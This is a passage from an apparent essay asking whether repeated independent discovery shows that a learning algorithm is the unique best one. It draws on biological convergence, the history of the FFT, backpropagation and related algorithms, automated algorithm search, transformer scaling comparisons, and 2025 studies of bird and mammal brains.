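More searching can help separate the two explanations. If a solution is merely easy to find, longer searches from unusual starting points should eventually turn up rivals that work as well. If it is the best, those searches should keep leading back to it. An algorithm that is easy to find and good enough may be all that matters for forecasting the first general AI, but forecasting its successors requires knowing whether a better one exists.

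### Homology and convergence

Biologists face the same problem when they compare species. Two species can share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, which is homology, or because their lineages evolved it separately, which is convergence. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper have the same basic arrangement of bones because humans, bats and whales all inherited it. If a thousand species inherit a trait from one ancestor, the trait still evolved only once. Its survival shows that it works, but not that the alternatives would have failed. To count convergences, biologists therefore have to reconstruct the family tree and count separate origins.

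The same body part can be both homologous and convergent. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because their last common ancestor had forelimbs but couldn't fly. Starting with the same bones also limited the kinds of wings they could evolve, whereas insect wings have no bones. Comparing the brains of birds and mammals raises the same difficulty, because both evolved from parts that their common ancestor already had.

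Convergence also has preconditions. Sharks and dolphins have similar streamlined bodies because both need to swim fast without wasting energy, even though dolphins descend from land mammals. But that pressure could act on the dolphin's ancestors only after they entered the water, and it produced this shape in animals that already had backbones. Many invertebrates in the same seas have very different bodies. So the resemblance supports a prediction about fast-swimming vertebrates, but not about sea animals in general.

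A selection pressure can shape only the lineages exposed to it, and it is often hard to tell how widely it applies. For example, if two groups of animals evolved the same learning circuit, the cause might be something that any general learner needs, or something specific to animals, such as having to learn from one short life with slow neurons and little energy. We would expect engineers to end up with the same circuit only in the first case.

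## Testing the cases of independent discovery in computing

The best-known algorithm that people have invented more than once is the fast Fourier transform (FFT). Carl Friedrich Gauss worked it out around 1805, and several people rediscovered the main idea over the next century and a half. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the version that made it famous. An AI model found a fundamentally faster method in the autumn of 2026, after decades in which most experts had believed that none existed.

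### What the fast Fourier transform does

A digital sound recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one moment. The Fourier transform turns this list into another of the same length, which gives the strength of each frequency in the recording. Apart from a scaling factor, it turns the N samples x_0, x_1, ..., x_(N−1) into

F_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N),

where the sum runs over all the samples and k runs from 0 to N − 1. The exponential describes a wave that goes through k full cycles during the recording. To find F_k, we multiply each sample by the wave's value at that moment and add up the results. Doing this separately for every frequency takes N² multiplications.

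The FFT gets the same answers with less work by handling the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately. Take the four samples 5, 1, 3 and 1. For k = 0 the wave always equals 1, so F_0 is 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10. For k = 2 it alternates between 1 and −1, so F_2 is 5 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 6. The FFT computes the subtotals 5 + 3 = 8 and 1 + 1 = 2 once, then adds them to get 10 and subtracts them to get 6. F_1 and F_3 similarly share the differences 5 − 3 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0, and both equal 2.

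In general, this trick replaces one transform of N samples with two transforms of N/2 samples, plus about N steps to combine them. We can then split each half again, and keep going until only single samples are left. With 1,024 samples, this takes ten rounds of about 1,024 steps, or about 10,240 in total, while the direct method takes 1,048,576. The FFT therefore takes about N log N steps, where log N is the number of times we can halve N before reaching 1.

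### How independent the discoveries were

Gauss wanted to calculate asteroid orbits from a few observations. His account was published in Latin in 1866, after his death, and hardly anyone noticed it. Carl Runge published a halving method for hand calculation in 1903. Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos used halving in 1942 to study how liquids scatter X-rays, but they credited Runge. Cooley and Tukey didn't mention Gauss, but they did cite a related method that I. J. Good had published in 1958. So there were probably about three independent discoveries, fewer than the names and dates alone suggest.

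These people also didn't all find exactly the same procedure. According to *Numerical and analytical strategies to propagate correlated uncertainties* (2026), Cooley and Tukey's version is the most common. Its basic form works only when the number of samples is a power of two. Viren (2025) explains in *Discrete Fourier Transform Speed in SPNG* that software uses other variants for other sizes, including slower special methods for sizes with large prime factors.

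Between 1805 and 1965, many people missed the faster method and calculated Fourier transforms the slow way, including programmers of early electronic computers. Still, three separate discoveries of the same trick are impressive, and it's easy to see why people took them as a sign that it was the right answer.

### Why experts thought it was the best possible

Later researchers improved the FFT only slightly. In *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, Alman and Rao (2023) list how many arithmetic operations each version needs, as a multiple of N log N. Cooley and Tukey's version needs 5 times N log N operations. Later versions lowered the multiple to 4 in 1968, 3.78 in 2004 and 3.77 in 2017, and Alman and Rao lowered it to 3.75. They report a popular conjecture that every method needs at least some fixed multiple of N log N operations, and cite the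 scarcity of improvements as one piece of evidence for it.

The 2004 improvement was hardly a case of three independent inventions. Three groups had independently analysed the new method or an equivalent one by 2007, but James Van Buskirk had already publicly posted software for it.

Mathematicians have proved that N log N steps are necessary, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumes that the algorithm never multiplies by a constant larger than 1 in size. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (Ailon, 2014) instead limits how much a calculation can magnify small errors. If no stage of the calculation has a condition number (a measure of this magnification) above R, the calculation needs at least a constant times (N log N)/R steps. So for a fixed R, the FFT is the best possible up to a constant factor.

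The repeated discovery of the FFT is a good example of a shared constraint. Everyone who discovered it needed accurate answers from arithmetic with a limited number of digits, so they were all likely to look among numerically well-behaved methods, where N log N is about the best anyone can do.

### What changed in 2026

In early October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the results included methods for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers that take fewer than N log N steps. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the papers.

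The first improvement was tiny. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives the new number of steps as N(log N)^(1−ε), with ε equal to 10^−13. For a million samples, this would save about three steps in every ten trillion, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Cook writes that the result has "absolutely no practical value, for now" but that it shows earlier assumptions about what was possible were wrong.

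Outside contributors then increased the saving. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, lowered the exponent of log N to about 0.99698. This was only about six billionths below the previous record, and they calculated that the underlying circuit allowed almost no further improvement. Anyone following these refinements might have concluded that researchers were nearing the true limit.

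On 24 November OpenAI published a different construction that brought the power of log N down to about 0.5, along with a proof that no method can go lower. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result is about linear circuits, the standard theoretical model for this problem, where each step adds two existing numbers after multiplying each by any constant. The proof shows that at least a constant times N√(log N) steps are necessary, and that N(log N)^(1/2+ε) steps are enough for any positive ε.

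The faster method takes a different approach from halving. It starts with a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs, and processes many inputs together. A polynomial then predicts most of the answers exactly. The places where the polynomial will fail are known in advance, and the method corrects those few answers separately.

The table ignores constant factors, which could be very large for the new method.

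| Samples | Direct method, N² | FFT, N log N | New optimum, N√(log N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 10,240 | about 3,240 |
| 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 21 million | about 4.7 million |

So repeated discovery showed that halving was easy to find, but not that it was the best method. A longer search from an unusual starting point eventually found a competing method, as we would expect if people had been converging on whatever was easiest to find.

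The new method makes very little difference at practical sizes. Maier points out that even a perfect implementation would be at most four or five times faster on a million samples, before counting its overhead. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time of real programs. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) sped up a common use of the FFT by up to 7.93 times by fitting it better to graphics chips.

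The FFT is still a practical choice if a method counts as practical when it needs less than a hundred times the computing of the best one. Ignoring constants, N log N becomes a hundred times larger than N√(log N) only when log N reaches 10,000. That would require 2^10,000 samples, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. This supports the view that convergence can be a decent guide to what engineers will use. But two very different procedures might both count as practical if the new one's overhead turns out to be modest.

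### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is another case where experts had a natural answer in mind. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to larger matrices block by block takes about n^2.81 operations.

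*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how decades of refinements had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected it to be 2, the lowest possible value, since the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 by a different approach based on multiplying polynomials, and in November it proved that no method can do better. At this exponent, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

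In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, though Aaronson knew of no strong argument either way. The experts had converged on an opinion that was mostly a guess, so their agreement added little evidence.

Researchers outside OpenAI soon proved again that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, but they had seen OpenAI's paper, so we can't count their proofs as independent discoveries. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns one of the constructions in OpenAI's paper into an explicit algorithm. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its overhead is too large for matrices of any realistic size. The November proof establishes the lowest possible exponent, but not that only one algorithm can reach it.

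### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is more directly relevant to general intelligence, because nearly all modern neural networks learn with it. In the early 1960s Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus developed much the same calculation in control theory. To find out how to steer an aircraft or a rocket, they worked backwards from its final position to see how each earlier steering decision had affected that position. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis, as a way of tracking rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun both published versions in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.

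The researchers in control theory shared ideas, but Linnainmaa was working on an unrelated problem, which is good evidence that he discovered backpropagation independently. It also helps that backpropagation is close to optimal for what it calculates. We could find how each weight affects the error by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs. Backpropagation gets all billion answers with only a few times the computation of a single run. No method could do much better, since finding the error at all takes one run.

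However, backpropagation calculates something that has only one right answer, like the position of Neptune. A given network with a given error has exactly one set of derivatives, and the chain rule of calculus provides an obvious way to get them. The independent discoveries of backpropagation show that people who want derivatives will find an efficient way to calculate them, but not that a learner needs derivatives.

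In 1985, a year before the famous backpropagation paper, Hinton published a different learning rule with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski. Their network, the Boltzmann machine, compares how often pairs of units are active together when it is processing data and when it is running freely, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. Unlike backpropagation, it doesn't send errors backwards. Researchers came to prefer backpropagation because it trained networks much faster on the available computers. This is some evidence for the unique-solution view, but it comes from comparing a few methods on one kind of hardware.

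### Temporal-difference learning

A program that plays a long game has to work out which positions are good before the result is known. Suppose it estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and then at 40% on its next turn. Temporal-difference learning treats the new estimate as more accurate and moves the old one towards it. If the program moves it a tenth of the way, its estimate for the first position falls to 58%. It can make this change without waiting for the game to end.

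Arthur Samuel used this idea in a draughts program at IBM in the 1950s. Ian Witten published a similar rule for automatic control in 1977. In the 1980s John Holland designed programs made of competing rules, in which each rule passed some of its reward back to the one before it. Richard Sutton gave the method its name and a mathematical theory in 1988.

But Sutton built on Samuel's work, and Holland also knew it well. This looks more like one idea that spread between fields than four separate discoveries. A better test of independence would be whether animal brains use the same method, and many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal this kind of prediction error.

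Temporal-difference learning also has a serious alternative, which is to wait until the game ends and adjust the estimates towards the final result. If the program in the example lost, it would move its first estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, to 54%. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning to play backgammon at close to the level of the world's best players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead trained its estimates on the final results of games, and became stronger at chess than any human. Both methods can produce very strong players, so the repeated use of one of them is weak evidence that it is the only practical option.

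### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is a way of reasoning about many uncertain facts that depend on each other. Imagine that the chance of rain each day depends only on whether it rained the day before, and we want to know the chance of rain on the thirtieth day. There are 2^30 possible sequences of wet and dry days, which is over a billion. We don't need to consider them all, because we can work out the chances of a wet and a dry day for each day in turn, using only the two numbers from the day before. This takes four multiplications for each day after the first, or 116 in total. Belief propagation extends this shortcut to networks that branch, with short summaries passed between neighbouring facts.

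Judea Pearl published the method in 1982, which seems late for an idea that needs only basic probability, partly because others had already found special cases. Robert Gallager used a similar procedure in the early 1960s to correct errors in transmitted messages, and Leonard Baum and colleagues developed one for chains of hidden events around 1970. In 1993 French engineers introduced turbo codes, which are very effective at correcting errors. Other researchers showed only several years later that the decoder was carrying out a form of Pearl's algorithm.

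The rest of the explanation is probably that few people had asked the general question. Many AI researchers in the 1970s built programs out of logical rules and attached rough certainty scores to them, so they weren't looking for an efficient way to calculate probabilities. Gallager's codes needed more computing power than most engineers of the time had, and the field neglected them for about thirty years.

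These rediscoveries are fairly convincing because the researchers worked in different fields and often didn't recognise each other's methods. But researchers overlooked the general form of this simple method until 1982, so they could also be overlooking rivals to today's learning algorithms. This weakens the case for treating the absence of known rivals as evidence that none exist.

Belief propagation also has practical alternatives. It gives exact answers when the network has no loops, but can give wrong ones when it does. Researchers often use random sampling instead, a very different method that dates from the 1950s.

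### Multiplicative weights

Researchers in machine learning, game theory and optimisation have all developed versions of the multiplicative weights algorithm. Suppose we have 1,000 weather forecasters and don't know which to trust. We give them equal weights, predict whatever the weighted majority predicts, and halve the weight of every forecaster who is wrong.

We can prove that this works well. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the total weight belongs to forecasters who were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If we make M mistakes, the total is at most 1,000 × (3/4)^M. A forecaster who makes m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and this can't be larger than the total. Rearranging gives

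M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log 1,000),

with the logarithm in base 2. If the best forecaster makes 10 mistakes, we make at most 48, even though we started with no idea who the best one was.

A version of multiplicative weights that chooses forecasters at random, in proportion to their weights, comes close to the best possible guarantee, so repeated discovery did lead people to a nearly optimal method here. But in 1957 James Hannan had found another approach, which adds random noise to each forecaster's record and follows whichever forecaster is then in the lead. Modern versions offer guarantees that are about as good. With one particular kind of noise, this method even picks each forecaster with exactly the same probability as multiplicative weights does. We could count them as two algorithms if we care about their steps, or as one if we care about the choices they lead to.

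Multiplicative weights resembles Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which also shifts weight towards whatever has predicted well. A general learner may well need something like this. It would also need a way to generate the forecasters, which multiplicative weights takes as given.

### Computable functions

In the 1930s several mathematicians tried to define which calculations a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used a system for rewriting expressions, in which the number 2 is an instruction to do something twice, and multiplying 2 by 3 means twice carrying out the instruction to do something three times. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Emil Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. All three published in 1936, and their definitions turned out to cover the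 same functions.

Turing and Post worked independently of each other, although they and Church had all been influenced by David Hilbert's questions about the foundations of mathematics and by Kurt Gödel's recent theorems. There were misses here too, such as the narrower definition Gödel used in 1931, which leaves out some functions that people can calculate by following rules, including one that Wilhelm Ackermann had published in 1928. But later attempts to define computation kept arriving at the same functions as Church, Turing and Post, so this is probably the most impressive convergence in the history of computing.

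They converged on a class of functions, though, not on a procedure for calculating them. Church's system and Turing's machine reach the same answer through completely different steps, and either can run mergesort, quicksort or any other algorithm. In Marr's terms, the agreement is at the computational level. If researchers someday agreed just as firmly on what a general intelligence can do, that definition could also cover many learners that work in entirely different ways.

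## Checking what automated search and competing laboratories arrive at

Human inventors read each other's work, so it is hard to tell how strong their agreement is as evidence. A program can search without using that work, by making random changes to algorithms and keeping the ones that perform well. If it arrives at the learning algorithm that people use, a shared source is a less likely explanation. But people still decide what the program can build and how to score the results, and those choices can steer it towards a familiar answer.

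### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) evolved machine learning algorithms from 65 simple mathematical operations, roughly the ones students know by the end of high school. These excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each algorithm was a short program with one part that set up a small memory, one that made a prediction, and one that changed the memory after receiving the right answer.

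All the programs started empty. At each step the search deleted the oldest program, picked about ten others at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy. In one experiment this produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation.

The team's setup for that experiment heavily favoured this result. They generated the training data with two-layer networks of the same kind, supplied only the operations such a network needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. The experiment shows that random changes to a program can produce backpropagation, but not that an unconstrained search would arrive at it.

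In a second experiment, which removed most of these restrictions, the programs had to sort small photographs into two classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network that people had designed. After tuning, the best program scored 84.1% on new photographs, compared with 82.2% for the network. The freer search had arrived at a form of gradient descent, but the program didn't need backpropagation because it had only one layer of weights, with no earlier layer to pass errors back to. This isn't strong evidence against backpropagation either, because the programs couldn't contain loops, and Real and colleagues admit that this made deep networks harder to find.

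They also repeated some searches many times and counted how many runs evolved each trick. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a trick that adds random noise inside the network, similar to the standard method dropout, but none of 30 did with 800 examples. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer. So the searches converged on these tricks because of the task. But every run started from the same backpropagation network, so we can't count backpropagation as something they converged on.

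### A reinforcement learning rule found by machine

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning. A much larger project at Google DeepMind followed. The team published it in *Nature*, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

In the larger project, many agents play different games, and one "meta-network" controls how all of them learn. It takes in each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for what the agent should do and predict. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The system then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' scores, and makes the changes that would have raised them. Afterwards, researchers freeze the meta-network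 and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The team discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games, and another, Disco103, using those games plus 46 other environments. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used to discover them. The rules also improved as the team added more varied games.

The results are more mixed when agents are small and have little time to learn. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed method from 2015 that uses a form of temporal-difference learning. Gaspard also ran a new discovery process, called GREMLIN, which started from random weights and used 16 games generated by random neural networks. The table gives average scores after 4 million training steps, and higher is better.

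| Game | Disco103 | GREMLIN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −227 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 47 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 178 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 282 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 189 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. This suggests that the discovered rule is not the best one at every scale, but it doesn't refute DeepMind's own Atari results, which came from much larger networks that took the screen as input and were trained for 200 million steps.

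Comparisons like these are also easy to get wrong. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reversed the controls partway through a simple catching game. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but the two methods were learning from different amounts of stored experience. With equal amounts, DQN did slightly better.

Disco103 resembles human-designed rules in some ways. Luo shows that it trains its estimates of future reward towards temporal-difference targets, but the designers built this part in, so it doesn't count as a rediscovery. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning the designers left open. Under the discovered rule, and unlike in the usual human designs, these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's own choices would soon be.

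The search could change an agent's training targets, but the agent still adjusted its weights by gradient descent. The project therefore provides some evidence about whether temporal-difference learning has rivals, but almost none about whether backpropagation does.

A good test of convergence would repeat the whole discovery process from many random starts, then check whether findings about one rule hold for the others. Gaspard did only one run and compared the rules by their scores. GREMLIN beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested but did worse than DQN on most of them, so it may have needed more training.

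Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) report convergence in *RLDiscover*. They had a language model rewrite parts of three human-designed reinforcement learning algorithms, running a separate search for each of 26 combinations of algorithm and task. In 24 of the 26, the best program replaced squared error, which the original algorithms used to train their estimates of future reward, with a measure that gives large mistakes less weight. Squared error counts a mistake of 10 a hundred times as much as a mistake of 1, so a few very wrong estimates can dominate training.

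This is a sensible change, but the searches weren't independent. The language model had almost certainly been trained on text about these error measures, which are so standard that Gaspard's version of DQN already used one. *RLDiscover* also started from algorithms that people had written. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise starts with standard algorithms and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them. Language models make these searches much more productive, but they reintroduce the shared source that automated search was supposed to remove.

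### One design in many laboratories

AI companies don't publish every detail of their best models, but nearly all the leading language models whose designs we know are transformers. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which scores how relevant the earlier words are to each word and combines information from them in proportion to those scores. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

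Most of this similarity is closer to homology than to convergence, because the transformer had one origin. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and other laboratories adopted it. Researchers also moved between companies. All eight of the transformer's inventors later left Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In addition, the laboratories use similar chips, which are good at multiplying large matrices. Transformers suit these chips because they can process all the words of a training text at once, while the older networks had to go through them one by one.

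Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a slightly better case. OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024 without publishing the full method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. But DeepSeek already knew that a method of this kind had worked.

So we learn very little from several laboratories using transformers, and much more from experiments that train transformers and competing architectures under the same conditions.

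### How far behind the rivals are

A rival design can be worse than a transformer by a constant factor, such as needing three times as much computing at every scale, or it can have a worse exponent and fall further behind as models improve. Suppose a transformer halves its remaining error with every tenfold increase in computing, while a rival needs a twentyfold increase. If they start level, the rival needs 8 times as much computing as the transformer after three halvings and 128 times as much after seven.

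Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that transformers have a different scaling exponent from LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the curves gives a gap of about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and several hundred times at 2023 budgets. By the hundredfold test, an LSTM was therefore a practical rival to the transformer in 2017 but not by 2023.

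The later figures are uncertain, because the largest network tested had only 29 million weights, and nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as into tuning transformers. The team also removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017, and found that these had changed only the constant. This finding fits Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that the details of architecture matter little, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers doesn't fit it.

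Two other rivals are still in use. Hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size, as state-space models do. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits the prediction error of each design to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data and E is the error that remains however large both become. The clearest difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The hybrid therefore learned more from the same data, but B is a constant, not an exponent.

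Diffusion language models start with text in which many words are hidden or scrambled, and restore it over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines an earlier estimate that they need 16 times as much computing as ordinary language models. It warns against extending the diffusion curve far beyond the experiments, because a small error in the exponent would change the answer a lot. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that one type of diffusion might even scale better than ordinary training, based on curves fitted to models with up to 570 million weights, not counting those that encode words. If the gap stays near 16-fold, diffusion easily passes the hundredfold test.

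Very different learners might also have similar curves because they are trained on the same language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measured properties of the text to predict how fast error falls with more data. One is how quickly the links between words fade with distance, and the other is how much easier the next word is to guess with more context. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was about 0.14, which matched the trained networks.

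All these rivals normally learn by gradient descent and backpropagation. The comparisons show that more than one architecture is practical, but they don't test a different learning algorithm.

### Where the progress came from

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two changes, the transformer and training on more data for a given size of network, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

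*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computing used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold, and improvements shared across the field had the effect of a further 7.5-fold increase. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, mostly with smaller models. Even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so gaps this large can evidently arise without a new learning algorithm.

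Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found that the best scores models reached with a given amount of computing were largely stable. On four of six benchmarks, the best scores of earlier models predicted those of later ones well. In mathematics, later models kept doing better.

Most of the recent progress at the frontier came from spending more on one basic design. This shows that the design scales well, but it also means that few alternatives have been tested at a comparable scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. The transformer's advantage, for example, was much smaller at low budgets. A better learning algorithm could already have been published without anyone paying to scale it up.

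### Whether language models already have the algorithm

Gietelink Oldenziel thinks today's language models already use roughly the right algorithm. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that they will therefore never scale to superintelligence, whatever training or tools developers add.

The main argument is based on the human cortex, which Byrnes regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Nobody knows how this algorithm works. If one of the many theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does what people do, but existing simulations are toy models. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. The conclusion depends on the cortex learning differently from today's networks, which Gietelink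 Oldenziel could dispute.

One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replied that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still be elegant. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the hypothesis.

The proof doesn't refute Byrnes, who never said that language models couldn't find one. It even supports the narrower point that an important result can stay hidden for a very long time, as the faster Fourier transform also did. But it is impressive evidence of what the current approach can do, and it counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would help find the next kind of AI only in the way that Google or a software library helps. After a year in which AI produced hundreds of new mathematical results, that prediction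 looks like a serious underestimate. If a better learning algorithm exists, AI may well find it.

Byrnes's example of what AI couldn't yet do was to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without any human help. Nobody had publicly reported an AI doing this by early December 2026. A founder has to choose goals, deal with people and learn from ambiguous results over several years, without the line-by-line checking that a mathematician can apply to a proof. We therefore can't infer from success in mathematics whether language models can do this kind of work.

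A language model that met this criterion would refute Byrnes's forecast, but an AI that hasn't met it might still have the right algorithm and lack only time, legal standing or permission. Most people have never built a billion-dollar company, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

Even if a language model passed, its algorithm might not be the only practical one. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need less than a thousandth of the computing used for the language models of 2022. If he is right, language models could reach general intelligence and still fail the hundredfold test. Even if the two needed similar amounts of computing, the unique-solution view could be right only if the cortex and the language model learn in much the same way.

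## Testing the convergent evolution of brains

The evolution of animal brains is a search that has run for more than 500 million years without influence from engineers. If distant lineages independently evolved the same way of learning, that would be better evidence for the unique-solution view than agreement between laboratories.

Birds and mammals are the best-studied comparison. Their last common ancestor, a lizardlike animal, lived about 320 million years ago, and some members of both groups have since become clever. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes ravens that plan ahead, crows that count and use tools, and chickadees that keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

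### The dispute over the bird brain

The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals it consists mostly of the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and most of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, many of them in a bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Anatomists in the early twentieth century therefore assumed that birds acted largely on reflex.

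In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that circuits in the DVR resembled those in the neocortex. Both have three groups of neurons. The first receives sensory signals relayed by the thalamus, the second combines them, and the third sends the results to other parts of the brain. In mammals the groups sit in different layers of the cortex, while in birds they sit in different clusters. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor.

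A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and came to the opposite conclusion. The neocortex grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, while the DVR grows from a lower part, which in mammals becomes areas involved in smell and emotion. Puelles argued that structures with such different beginnings must have evolved separately.

Birds and mammals count as one origin of the circuit if Karten was right that the resemblance is homology, and as two if Puelles was right.

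### What the 2025 studies found

In February 2025 *Science* published three papers that bear on this dispute. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, came from Fernando García-Moreno's group, which tracked when and where neurons form in chickens, mice and geckos. The team gave chick embryos a chemical on the fourth, sixth or eighth day of incubation. Dividing cells build this chemical into their DNA, so it marks the neurons born around that time. The team could then see which station of the circuit those neurons had joined.

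In the chicken's DVR, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus formed first. In the mouse, other cortical neurons form before those, and the last to form are neurons that combine signals. Chickens have a second three-station circuit in the hyperpallium, which grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. There, when a neuron formed didn't predict its role. In geckos, the upper circuit seemed to form as it does in mice and the lower one as it does in chickens, but the team had only eight gecko embryos and did no statistical tests on them.

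Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in 3,123 young chicken neurons and the same number from mice. They pooled the neurons and sorted them by gene activity into six groups of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less active. Four of the excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, but none of the inhibitory groups did. The team concluded that both lineages kept the inhibitory neurons of their common ancestor but evolved their excitatory circuits separately.

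The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), came from Henrik Kaessmann's group and compared adult and developing chicken brains with those of mice and reptiles. The group also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were similar too, but those in the rest of the pallium had diverged. In a 2024 preprint of the same work, Zaremba and colleagues reported that the neurons that receive sensory signals in the chicken's DVR look more like mouse neurons that process smells than like the mouse neurons with the same job. Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types."

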